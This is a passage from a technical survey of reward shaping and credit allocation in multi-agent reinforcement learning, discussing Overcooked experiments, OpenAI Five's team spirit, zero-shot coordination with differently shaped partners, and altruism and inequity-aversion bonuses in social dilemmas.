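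This resembles the fixed bonus that made failure worthwhile in Boutilier's game, but here valid soup was still the better use of the same onions, even for a cook that cared only about its own reward. Three onions can make three one-onion soups, which earn the cook 15 in pickup bonuses, or one valid soup, which earns 5 for the pickup and 20 for the delivery. The cook's bonuses for putting onions in the pot are the same either way.

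The cook may not have had enough onions. Together, the 407 soups contained just under three onions per episode, barely enough for one valid soup. A cook that waited for the third onion would often have still been waiting when the episode ended, so taking 5 at a time may have been a reasonable response to a supplier that passed so few onions. The supplier got no bonus when one of its onions went into the pot.

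### Repairing the reward step by step

Urgun and Gungor had a language model revise the reward program using a diagnostic module that they wrote for each task and fixed before the search began. The module measures which actions a candidate reward favours and how it divides credit between the agents. For the first measurement, it subtracts the reward for staying in place from the reward for an undesirable event. A positive gap means the reward encourages the event. Under native shaping, the gap was +5.00 for picking up an invalid soup and zero for starting to cook one.

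The search ran for two rounds, with two candidate programs in each. The model could also request up to eight trial runs at a quarter of the normal length. The diagnostics guided the revisions, but task return alone determined the winner. The table shows the repair in Forced Coordination, with one training run per reward, all using the same random seed.

| Reward | Gap for picking up an invalid soup | Task return | Invalid soups per episode |
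|---|---|---|---|
| Native shaping | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Penalties for invalid events | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Shared credit for placing ingredients added | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Pickup gap corrected | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
| Pickup gap corrected and supplier credited for valid soups | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

Penalising the invalid events stopped the agents from making bad soup, as intended, but they didn't make any good soup either.

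The return jumped when the model added shared credit for useful ingredient placements, even though that version still had a very slightly positive pickup gap. The same revision also introduced a small penalty for holding a dish too early, so the trace does not isolate the effect of sharing. The next round closed the pickup loophole, the most obvious flaw in the code, by turning the gap negative. This added only 0.6 to the return, or one more soup in thirty episodes.

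Urgun and Gungor also tested a hand-designed "manual reward" that leaves the loophole open. It has the same terms as native shaping but shares the bonuses between the two agents. Pairs trained on it still delivered 1.20 invalid soups per episode, compared with 0.17 for the repaired reward, but they reached an average return of 65.6.

### Moving the credit without changing the total

Native shaping and the manual reward form one test of credit allocation, since they reward the same events with the same team total and differ only in who is paid. For a second test, Urgun and Gungor took the repaired reward that had won the search and changed only its credit for placing ingredients. In the original, agent $i$ receives

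$$\rho_i = \alpha\,\ell_i + \beta\sum_j \ell_j,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the signal that agent $i$ has made a useful placement, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1.5$. Only the cook can reach the pots. When it adds a useful onion, its own signal is 1 and the supplier's is 0, so the cook gets $3 + 1.5 = 4.5$ and the supplier gets 1.5. The altered version pays

$$\tilde\rho_i = (\alpha + 2\beta)\,\ell_i,$$

which gives the cook 6 and the supplier nothing. The team receives 6 in both versions.

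All other terms stayed the same. When the change would have pushed an agent's bonus past the program's limits, Urgun and Gungor scaled the change down without altering the team total. They fixed this rule before seeing any final outcome, and a replay of all 120,000 steps from the final evaluations confirmed that the team total had not changed.

| Reward | Credit shared | Credit to acting cook only | Drop, with 95% interval |
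|---|---|---|---|
| Manual reward | 65.6 | 0.4 | 65.2 (40.9 to 91.6) |
| Repaired reward | about 68 | 0.4 | 67.7 (52.5 to 83.6) |

In both rows, the return fell in all five paired runs. With the repaired reward, useful placements dropped from 13.8 per episode to 2.1, fewer than the three onions needed for one soup. Five runs is a small sample, but the drop is so large compared with the variation between runs that chance is unlikely to explain it.

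The pair got no soups when the loophole was closed but the placement credit wasn't shared, and three soups per episode when the credit was shared with the loophole still open.

### Why the supplier stopped

Any of the three effects of an auxiliary reward could be at work here. Urgun and Gungor attribute their result to the supplier no longer supplying once it receives no share of the credit. This suggests that the supplier's best response changed, and so did the set of equilibria. However, the supplier lost only its share of the placement credit and still earned 20 for every valid soup.

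Suppose the cook is already competent. If we ignore the smaller terms and use the placement values before weighting, a supplier that passes three onions and a dish earns $20 + 3 \times 1.5 = 24.5$ per soup when the credit is shared, and 20 when it is not. A supplier that passes nothing earns nothing in either case. Supplying is therefore still the best response to a competent cook, and cooperation is still an equilibrium. The new allocation removed less than a fifth of the supplier's reward per soup. If the agents were choosing between behaviours they already knew, that loss would not easily explain why the return fell from about 68 to 0.4.

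Early in training they know neither behaviour. Suppose that when an untrained supplier leaves an item on the counter, it has a one-in-ten chance of reaching its proper place. Under shared credit, the supplier gets a reward for one onion in ten. The delivery reward requires all four hand-offs to succeed, which at the same odds happens once in ten thousand attempts, and then the cook still has to serve the soup. The actual odds are unknown, but any plausible numbers give the same pattern. Shared credit lets the supplier learn early that passing onions is useful, instead of waiting for a delivery that may never come.

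The failure seems most accurately described as one of learning, though it could also pass for equilibrium selection, because mutual idleness is an equilibrium too. If the supplier passes nothing, the cook cannot gain by changing its behaviour, and if the cook ignores the counter, the supplier gains nothing by filling it. But this equilibrium exists under both allocations, and it has none of the appeal of the safe route in Boutilier's game, which guaranteed a reward of 9. Agents remain in it because they rarely experience anything better.

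Evidence from another simulator supports this reading. In *GARDEN*, a study of rewards that transfer between tasks, Urgun (2026) also trained pairs on Forced Coordination. The built-in bonuses there are 3 for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a needed dish and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. These bonuses go only to the acting agent, while the delivery reward goes to the team. After about five million steps, the ten trained pairs had a steady, non-zero return, with a standard error of 3.4% of the mean. No pair can have ended at zero, because even one would have pushed the standard error above 11%. A reward program written by a language model still raised the return by 58%. Rewarding only the acting cook did not prevent cooperation here, though the comparison is loose because the simulators, and perhaps the recipe rules, differ.

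A more direct test would start with a pair that has learned to cook with shared credit, move all the placement credit to the cook and continue training. If the supplier kept supplying, the equilibrium would have survived the change, and the original pairs would have simply failed to learn it. If the supplier gradually stopped, the arithmetic above would be incomplete. Urgun and Gungor doubled the training budget for several rewards, but not for the versions that credited only the acting cook, so those pairs might have caught up with more training.

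In other games, reallocating a bonus does move the equilibrium. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a one-step game in which two agents each choose a number. The team does best, with a return of −3/2, when the choices average 1/2 and −1/2. Each agent also receives guiding rewards that favour numbers near +1 and −1, and the designer sets the weights on these rewards. If both agents have the same weights, the best equilibrium falls short of the team optimum by 1/16. Giving each agent its own suitable weights restores the optimum. If the designer then swaps the two agents' weights, learning that starts with both choices at zero stays there, with a return of −7/4, which is worse than with the best common weights. More training would not help these agents, though it might well help the supplier.

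The allocation result does not carry over to learners trained on a single team reward, as Urgun and Gungor acknowledge. Such learners are in use today. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent in a group of language models on one collective signal, with no credit for individual contributions. Even for learners that can distinguish individual rewards, how rewards are allocated does not always matter. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) replaced individual rewards with a team reward in a fully observable setting and found little effect on MAPPO and no harm to independent learners. Forced Coordination is probably close to a worst case, because the supplier's contribution becomes visible only when the other cook acts on it.

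### How much better the repaired reward is

The allocation result is clearer than the ranking of the rewards. Urgun and Gungor compared five rewards on Forced Coordination and two other tasks. In Asymmetric Advantages, another Overcooked layout, each side of the kitchen is closer to different resources. In Level-Based Foraging, agents must gather at the same piece of food to collect it. The five rewards included the task reward, the manual reward, one from a search modelled on Eureka, and one from the same language-model agent without the diagnostic module. Eureka is an earlier method in which a language model rewrites reward code after reading training statistics. The table gives the average task return and standard deviation over five training runs.

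| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.704 ± 0.316 |
| Manual reward | 65.6 ± 32.7 | 194.8 ± 113.0 | 0.664 ± 0.215 |
| Eureka-style search | 65.1 ± 15.4 | 345.3 ± 25.8 | 0.742 ± 0.330 |
| Agent without module | 37.3 ± 36.2 | 372.1 ± 33.2 | 0.747 ± 0.212 |
| Agent with module | 87.2 ± 27.4 | 380.4 ± 37.6 | 0.882 ± 0.069 |

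The agent with the module has the highest average in every column. In Forced Coordination, though, the 95% interval for its gain over the manual reward includes zero (−8.8 to 50.3). The intervals for its gains over the Eureka-style search (2.5 to 41.7) and over the agent without the module (5.9 to 93.9) exclude zero, but they come from only five paired runs, and intervals of this kind tend to be too narrow with so few. After twice the training, the repaired reward reached 168.0 ± 12.8, only 4.9 ahead of the Eureka-style reward, and all three intervals included zero. The evidence for faster learning is stronger. Averaged over the longer training, the repaired reward's lead over the Eureka-style reward was 12.6, with an interval from 4.8 to 18.5.

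The repaired reward's scores also show how misleading a single figure can be. It returned 128.7 on the seed used during its development, but averaged 87.2 over five new seeds and about 68 over the five seeds of the allocation test. A drop after development is expected because the search picks the candidate that scored best in development, which is partly luck. The gap between the two later averages is ordinary variation between small samples, yet it is nearly as large as the reward's lead over the manual reward in the main comparison.

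In Asymmetric Advantages, the module added little. The agent without it had already found terms that discouraged incomplete recipes, and the agents with and without the module finished 8 points apart.

In the foraging task, the module diagnosed a different kind of problem. The manual reward rewarded each agent for approaching the food nearest to it. An agent received +0.056 on average for steps that brought it closer to that food but moved the team away from its common target, and only +0.031 for progress towards the common target. The repaired reward changed these values to −0.010 and +0.086, and the agents collected all the food in 75.3% of episodes, compared with 43.3% under the manual reward.

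The misdirected manual bonus made learning faster but left the final result about the same. Agents trained on the task reward alone cleared the food in 46.0% of episodes, and their return differed from that of agents trained on the manual reward by far less than the variation between runs. These results give little reason to conclude that the bonus had been pulling the foragers apart. The repaired reward's advantage may come as much from its larger reward for common progress as from the removal of the fault.

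Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once per condition, so it is unclear whether a second search would find an equally good reward. They also used a single language model and teams of two. In a larger team, sharing a bonus among everyone would bring back the noise problem of team rewards, and a designer would have to decide who contributed to what. Difference rewards, which reward an agent for what the team would have lost without it, are one answer, and a later section compares them with others. Each agent also worked only with the partner it had trained with. The next section covers partners trained with different bonuses.

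### Team spirit in Dota 2

The question of how much credit to share came up earlier, and at a far larger scale, in OpenAI Five. This system played the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions. OpenAI (2018) had introduced a setting called team spirit when the system first beat amateur teams, and Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the formula. If hero $i$ earns an individual reward $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero learns from

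$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho.$$

With team spirit $\tau = 0$, each hero keeps what it earns, and with $\tau = 1$ the five split everything equally. The team total is the same for every value of $\tau$, so changing $\tau$ tests allocation, as Urgun and Gungor did. Their repaired reward is equivalent to $\tau = 0.5$. For a placement worth 6 to the cook, the average over the two agents is 3, so the cook gets $3 + 1.5 = 4.5$ and the supplier gets 1.5. The altered version corresponds to $\tau = 0$.

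Berner and colleagues wanted to end at $\tau = 1$, since the goal was a team win. They started lower because sharing less reward reduces noise while the heroes are still learning to fight individually. The 2018 announcement described $\tau$ rising from 0 to 1 over training, while the 2019 paper lists 0.3 to 1.0 for the main run. A second run, trained from scratch with the final settings, went from 0.3 to 0.8 and reached the same level of skill before its planned increase to 1.0.

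In comparison runs, a team spirit of 0 worked best at the very beginning. Values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues expected 1.0 to be best late in training, but the runs were too short to test this.

Keeping credit individual helped the heroes at first but was disastrous in Forced Coordination, probably because the agents differ in how much reward they can get by themselves. A Dota hero collects gold and experience through its own actions, and the reward includes both, so even a selfish hero starts to learn skills that the team will need later. The supplier gets no comparable reward for passing an onion. Its work leads to a reward only through an event on the cook's side of the counter, and with $\tau = 0$ the supplier gets no reward for that event.

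Berner and colleagues also found a less obvious problem involving Divine Rapier, a powerful item that falls to the ground when its holder dies. Any hero, friend or enemy, can then pick it up. In the second run, the agents' skill declined as they began to use the item, but kept improving when the researchers banned it. The main run had shown no such problem. They hypothesize that this was because the main run introduced the item only after team spirit had reached 1. At lower settings, an expensive item changing hands may make individual rewards so variable that the agents cannot learn to predict them.

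### Separate policies for the individual and the team

Team spirit blends two rewards into one, so someone has to choose the blend and when to change it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid blending by giving each agent two policies, one that learns from frequent individual rewards and one that learns from the rare team reward. Constraints limit how much the two policies can differ, so the team policy can learn skills from the individual one without changing its own objective. Yang and colleagues' MATE, described in the previous section, uses a similar separation.

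In simulated football and a set of simple movement tasks, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that their method clearly outperformed the alternatives, even when the individual rewards were misleading or conflicted with the team reward. The method would suit a bonus like the one for picking up any cooked soup, since the team policy would never receive it. The supplier's problem is harder because, if the individual reward goes only to the cook who acts, the supplier's individual policy has little to learn from, and its team policy still gets no reward until the first soup is delivered. Separating the rewards protects the team from a bad bonus, but the designer still has to find a bonus that reaches the supplier.

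## Partners trained with different bonuses

The two cooks in the last section trained together and worked only with each other. In practice, an agent may have to work with one from another company, whose designers wanted the same result but added different bonuses during training. Two teams can each do their task perfectly and still fail when they swap members. How much of that failure comes from the bonuses is harder to establish, because agents that haven't trained together often fail even when their rewards were identical.

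### Conventions and cross-play

*ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that lets them coordinate once they know it. If all cars drive on the right, drivers can avoid collisions without knowing where anyone else is going. Driving on the left would work just as well, so the task itself does not determine which side to use.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score 1 if they choose the same one. Agents that train together settle on a lever and score 1 every time. Agents that have not trained together can only guess, so they score 0.1 on average. If one of the levers is worth 0.9 instead of 1, agents that train together avoid it. But it is the only lever that new partners can single out, and guessing among the other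 nine yields 0.11 on average. The paper's method, other-play, shuffles the labels of interchangeable actions during training so that agents cannot rely on an arbitrary choice. Agents trained this way learned to pull the 0.9 lever, and scored 0.9 with new partners too.

The general problem is zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents must work together without further training or any agreement on strategy. Researchers measure success with the cross-play score. For two pairs of agents, $A$ and $B$, it is the average over the two ways of mixing them:

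$$\text{XP}(A,B) = \frac{J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)}{2},$$

where $J(A_1,B_2)$ is the expected task return when the first player from pair $A$ works with the second player from pair $B$. The self-play score is what a pair earns with its own members. A large gap between the two scores means that the agents depend on something specific to their training partners.

### How a bonus can settle the convention

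A divided kitchen like Forced Coordination might have two equally good places on the counter for passing onions, left and right. If one designer gives a higher potential to states with an onion waiting on the left, and another favours the right, each designer's pair of agents can learn to deliver three soups, scoring 60. But if the pairs swap members, the onions pile up at one end of the counter while the cook waits at the other, and the cross-play score is 0.

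Both bonuses would pass the tests in the previous sections. They are potential-based, so they leave the equilibria unchanged. In each team, the supplier and the cook learn their parts and achieve the highest possible task return. But each bonus also determines which equilibrium its team learns, and the two teams have learned different ones, which no test within either team can detect.

Without any bonus, each pair would pick a side by chance, and strangers would match half the time and earn 30 on average. If both designers had favoured the left, strangers would earn the full 60. A shared bonus can therefore help strangers coordinate, and the harm comes from the difference between bonuses. Measuring that harm requires comparing strangers who trained with the same bonus to strangers who trained with different ones.

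Many methods for zero-shot coordination assume that all designers train on the same game and know that they do. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) drops this assumption by training agents across many games and giving each agent its own inaccurate version of each game. Designers who add different bonuses also train on different games, although the task reward is the same. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studies a related setting in which the goals themselves can differ. One agent may want apples and its teammate oranges, and sometimes each does better working alone.

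### Strangers who had the same reward

A low cross-play score does not prove that two agents follow incompatible conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten pairs of agents on each of five Overcooked layouts, with the same reward but different random seeds. In Cramped Room, agents scored 257 with partners from other pairs and 259 with their own partners. The corresponding scores were 138 and 199 in Forced Coordination, and 59 and 163 in Counter Circuit.

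Gessler and colleagues suspected that many agents failed with strangers because small differences in movement or timing led to situations the agents had never seen. They collected states from episodes between mismatched partners and used them as starting points for further training. Each agent continued to train only with its own partner, so different pairs could not agree on a convention. The score with strangers still rose to 193 in Forced Coordination and 140 in Counter Circuit, so most of the original gap had come from unfamiliar states.

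A bonus may make a partner follow a different convention, but it may also just change how the partner moves, or leave it bad at the game. Any study of partners trained with different bonuses has to allow for all three possibilities.

### Ten shapings and a vote

Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, tried to build agents that can work with such partners. Everyone in their experiments has the same Overcooked task reward, but the training reward is

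$$R(s,a) = R_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k f_k,$$

where each weight $w_k$ lies between 0 and 10. Three of the features $f_k$ reward putting an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish and picking up a soup. The other three reward being close to the dish dispenser, a pot or a soup. As Powell and colleagues describe them, agents never pay these bonuses back, so the shaping can change the equilibria as well as the choice between them.

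TrajeDi, an existing method, trains a population of agents while pushing them to behave differently from one another. It also trains one extra agent as a best response to the whole population. Powell and colleagues ran TrajeDi with ten different shapings and combined the ten best-response agents into an ensemble that acts as a single player. At each step, every member proposes an action and the ensemble takes the most common one.

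They chose the ten shapings in four ways:

- Random selection draws every weight uniformly from its range.
- The stratified grid splits each weight's range into ten equal parts, draws one value from each part and combines the values at random.
- The surrogate network is a small neural network that learned from 41 earlier training results to predict task reward from the weights. It scored 1,000 random shapings, and the researchers kept the ones with the best predictions.
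- A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received the same 41 results and the code, with a request for shapings that would perform well and produce varied behaviour.

The test partners were ordinary MAPPO agents, each trained with randomly chosen weights that the ensemble had not encountered. The three baselines were a single TrajeDi agent, an ensemble of ten TrajeDi agents that all used the same standard shaping, and hidden-utility self-play, an earlier method for handling partners with different preferences. The table gives the average task reward with the test partners. The agents share one kitchen in Random3, while the other two layouts separate them and make cooperation more important.

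| Method | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single TrajeDi agent | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |
| Ensemble, one shaping | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ensemble, random | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ensemble, language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ensemble, surrogate network | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Ensemble, stratified grid | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |

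The two strongest methods, the surrogate network and the stratified grid, beat the ensembled baseline by 62.2% to 119.2%, depending on the layout. Voting accounts for much of the remaining improvement. On Random3 it raised the baseline's score from 20.6 to 67.4, even though all ten ensemble members had trained with the same shaping. Hidden-utility self-play produces a single policy and so did not benefit from voting, which makes its low scores weak evidence of how it would compare on equal terms.

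### Evidence for the remedy and for the cause

The method works as a remedy in these three kitchens. The stratified grid is the cleanest evidence that varied shapings help, because it used no information about which shapings train well and its ensemble was the same size as the baseline's. Random selection also beat the baseline on every layout, by 27% to 51%, even though three of its ten shapings on Random3 trained very poorly and the resulting agents still voted.

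It is less clear that variety is the reason. The surrogate network's shapings were the least varied of the four methods, with average weights of at least 9.5 out of 10 on all three event bonuses, yet this method had the highest score on two of the three layouts. Strong bonuses may simply have produced more competent agents. An ensemble of ten agents that all used the best single shaping would help separate the two explanations, but Powell and colleagues compared their methods only with repetitions of the standard shaping.

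The evidence about the cause is even weaker. Powell and colleagues argue that existing methods fall short because they assume identical rewards. Testing this would require pairing the same agents with unfamiliar partners of similar skill, some trained on the same shaping as the agents and others on different shapings. The paper does not include that comparison. Its final evaluation uses only partners with randomly chosen shapings. Brief checks during training used partners with the same shapings, but they tested individual agents that were still learning, so their scores are not comparable with the final ones.

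Weak partners could also explain part of the low scores. The test partners' weights were random, like those of the random ensemble, in which three of ten shapings failed on Random3. If three in ten test partners also scored almost nothing with any teammate, even an ideal teammate would lose nearly 30% of its average score. The paper does not report how the final test partners scored with their own teammates, so it is unclear whether 20.6 is close to the best score possible with them. Weak partners would affect the ranking of the methods less, because they would lower every method's score.

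In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents play worse with unfamiliar partners trained in a different version of the learning program. They trained agents with other-play in 22 versions, which differed in details such as network size and discount factor, and discarded the 11 versions whose agents played badly with their own training partners. Among the rest, agents that had not trained together scored 4.89 on average when they came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different versions, a negligible difference. Repeating the experiment with 22 different bonuses in place of the 22 versions would provide the missing test of whether different bonuses cause agents to fail together.

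### A partner who prefers tomatoes

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced hidden-utility self-play, provides better evidence that a difference in preferences can ruin teamwork. In its Distant Tomato layout, the cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away. Partners trained on the task reward all learned to cook onions. An agent that had practised only with them kept adding onions to the pot of a partner that preferred tomatoes, which made a worthless mixture.

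Hidden-utility self-play prepares an agent for partners trained with different bonuses. It trains pairs in which one player learns from the task reward and the other from a hidden reward, a weighted sum of events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. Yu and colleagues drew many sets of weights at random, trained a pair on each and removed partners whose behaviour was too similar. They combined the remaining partners with others trained on the task reward, then trained a final agent to work with the whole pool.

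Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. A hidden reward of zero everywhere is enough, because it makes every policy a best response. The theorem therefore does not establish that randomly chosen weights will produce the partners an agent later meets.

With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, agents from three earlier methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3, while the agent from hidden-utility self-play scored 277.9. Since one agent scored well with this partner, the earlier agents did not fail because the partner was too weak to work with. However, the partner's preference was written by hand and was stronger than an ordinary training bonus might produce.

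*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this comparison with a measure called best-response proximity, which is an agent's score with a partner divided by the score of an agent trained as a best response to that partner. In Distant Tomato, a best response would score at least 277.9, so the earlier agents reached at most about 8% of what was possible. Powell and colleagues used the ZSC-Eval code but reported average rewards, which do not show the highest score possible with each partner.

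ZSC-Eval creates its test partners by adding random event bonuses to one player's game reward. Results with these partners were closer to results with people than those from partners trained without such bonuses. In Counter Circuit, tests with the bonus-trained partners ranked five training methods in the same order as tests with human players, whereas the ranking from ordinary self-play partners had a correlation of only 0.10 with the human ranking. Five methods is a small sample, but the result suggests that partners with varied bonuses are useful for testing even if nobody plans to deploy them. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) trains its test partners in this way and keeps them out of the main agent's training.

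### Drivers with different priorities

Self-driving cars are the usual example of agents that share a task but come from different designers. Drivers trained separately can still be compatible. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested drivers from five training runs that differed only in their random seeds and found that they did about as well with one another as with copies of themselves.

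Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, varied the other drivers' rewards. They trained one policy that takes reward weights as input, then used three settings of the weights to create aggressive, normal and cautious traffic. The table shows scores out of 100 on 1,000 highly interactive scenes. The self-play planner learned to drive among copies of itself, while the rule-based planner follows fixed rules and had no training partners.

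| Planner | Self-play traffic | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59.5 | 46.5 | 42.6 | 40.1 |
| Rule-based | 29.2 | 20.8 | 14.0 | 8.4 |

These columns alone do not establish Distelzweig and colleagues' conclusion that self-play drivers overfit to the traffic they trained with. The rule-based planner cannot have overfitted to any training partner, yet it lost about 21 points between self-play and cautious traffic, slightly more than the self-play planner did. Cautious traffic may simply be harder to drive in. Their conclusion has better support from results, not shown in the table, in traffic that imitates recorded human driving. In that traffic, the self-play planner fell to 47.2 while the rule-based planner rose slightly to 30.4. But the imitation drivers differ from the self-play planner in much more than their bonuses.

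One possible remedy is to train drivers with different priorities together from the start. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, gave each simulated driver its own random reward weights, so that some prioritised avoiding collisions above all else, while others largely ignored collisions and focused on staying in the centre of the lane. Each driver can observe its own weights but can only infer other drivers' priorities from how they move.

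## Rewarding agents for what happens to others

Most of the bonuses in the previous sections rewarded events in a task, such as putting an onion in a pot. A designer can also reward an agent for what happens to the other agents, for example how much reward they collect or how many options they have. Such rewards can make cooperation stable in games where agents that learn only from their own payoffs usually fail to cooperate. They can also leave a generous agent with nothing, or lead an agent to help one person by getting in another's way.

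### How much altruism a dilemma needs

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each agent receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 5 and its partner receives 0. Suppose each agent also receives $\alpha$ times the other's payoff during training. Unlike a transfer of reward between agents, this bonus doesn't reduce what the other agent receives.

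Against a partner that cooperates, cooperating earns $3 + 3\alpha$ and defecting earns 5, so cooperating is better if $\alpha$ exceeds 2/3. Against a partner that defects, cooperating earns $5\alpha$ and defecting earns $1 + \alpha$, so cooperating is better if $\alpha$ exceeds 1/4.

| Altruism weight | Best response to a cooperator | Best response to a defector | Pure equilibria | Task payoffs |
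|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defect | Defect | Both defect | 1 and 1 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Defect | Cooperate | One cooperates, the other defects | 0 and 5, or 5 and 0 |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate | 3 and 3 |

The two thresholds differ because cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, whereas cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's by 2 and raises the partner's by 3. As $\alpha$ rises, an agent therefore starts cooperating with defectors before it stops exploiting cooperators.

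In the middle range, the total task payoff rises from 2 to 5, an improvement if only the total matters. But the agents now have to settle which of them will cooperate, a coordination problem absent from the original game. They may also randomise. At $\alpha = 1/2$, there is an equilibrium in which each cooperates with probability 2/3, so both defect one time in nine. Agents trained in separate pairs can also fail to coordinate, since two that have each learned to be the defector will earn 1 each when paired.

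Now suppose only one agent has the bonus. If $\alpha$ is above 1/4, that agent cooperates while the other defects, and the task payoffs are 0 and 5. The case $\alpha = 1$ is the first section's example of a player rewarded for the sum of both payoffs. A designer who controls both agents can make mutual cooperation stable by giving them a large enough bonus. If the designer controls only one agent, adding such a bonus lowers that agent's task payoff from 1 to 0.

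### Prosocial agents in stag hunts

A lone altruist does better in a stag hunt, where both agents prefer the same equilibrium and the difficulty is reaching it. In the first section's version, two stag hunters get 4 each, a hare hunter always gets 3 and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. With the altruism bonus, hunting stag is the better choice if the partner does so with probability above

$$p^* = \frac{3}{4(1+\alpha)}.$$

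The threshold is 3/4 for a selfish agent and 3/8 for one with the full bonus ($\alpha = 1$). The second agent therefore moves towards stag even if its partner starts by acting at random, and the partner may then learn to follow.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, proved a general version of this result. They give an agent's own reward a weight of $1-w$ and its partner's a weight of $w$. Their $w = 1/2$ therefore corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, and the dilemma's thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 become 1/5 and 2/5. Raising either agent's $w$ enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting together. If either agent's $w$ is high enough, the pair ends up hunting together from any starting beliefs short of certainty. In the example above, that requires $w = 1$, so the agent ignores its own reward.

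In simulations of the two-player game with policy-gradient learners, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. With five players, the effect depended on who played with whom. When four agents each played only with a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the group's chances of hunting together. When all five agents played with each other, a single prosocial agent had little effect.

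In a third five-player game, even a fully prosocial group coordinated poorly. Each player chose an effort level from 0 to 5 and received a reward that depended on the lowest effort in the group, minus a penalty for its own effort. If everyone is at level 2, an agent that moves to level 3 alone takes a larger penalty and helps nobody, because the minimum is still 2. Adding the others' rewards to its own gives it no reason to move, so every equal level of effort remains an equilibrium.

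Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained agents on small grids. In one game, picking a ripe plant gave both agents 2 points, and picking an unripe one gave 1 point to the agent that picked it. Making one agent prosocial helped, because agents moving at random often came across ripe plants and the other agent could easily learn to wait for plants to ripen. In a grid version of the stag hunt, one prosocial agent helped little. The stag chased the nearest agent. Early in training, that agent usually met the stag alone, took the penalty and learned to stay away, even if it was prosocial. When both agents were prosocial, each also had a reason to keep the other from meeting the stag alone. The bonus made joint hunting more attractive with either one or two prosocial agents, but the agents had to experience a joint hunt before they could learn its value.

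The paper warns that a prosocial agent can be exploited in a social dilemma and that adding other agents' rewards to its own makes the learning signal noisier. It recommends keeping an agent selfish if its partner cannot adapt, because the agent then cannot lead the partner towards the better equilibrium.

### Penalties for being ahead or behind

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) rewarded agents for equality instead of for others' success. It tested the idea in Cleanup and Harvest, two grid games that have since become standard tests of cooperation. Five agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and any agent can give up 1 point to fine another 50.

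In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone removes waste from a river some distance from the orchard. Agents earn nothing for cleaning, so each does better by staying among the apples while others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch never recovers once agents have picked all its apples. Each agent gains by picking quickly, even though the group would do better if everyone held back.

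The added reward comes from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With $N$ agents, agent $i$ learns from

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{v}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{g}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

The first penalty applies when others have more reward than the agent, and the second when the agent has more than they do. Hughes and colleagues compare these to envy and guilt. Because agents in these games collect apples at different times, the penalties compare running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. The best results came with an envy weight $v$ of 5 and a guilt weight $g$ of 0.05.

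In the prisoner's dilemma, guilt has the opposite effect to mild altruism. A lone defector is 5 ahead of its partner and receives $5 - 5g$, so when $g$ is above 2/5, an agent does better to cooperate with a cooperator. Guilt gives it no reason to cooperate with a defector, because a lone cooperator is behind its partner. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. A guilty agent protects itself by defecting against a defector, but it cannot establish cooperation alone.

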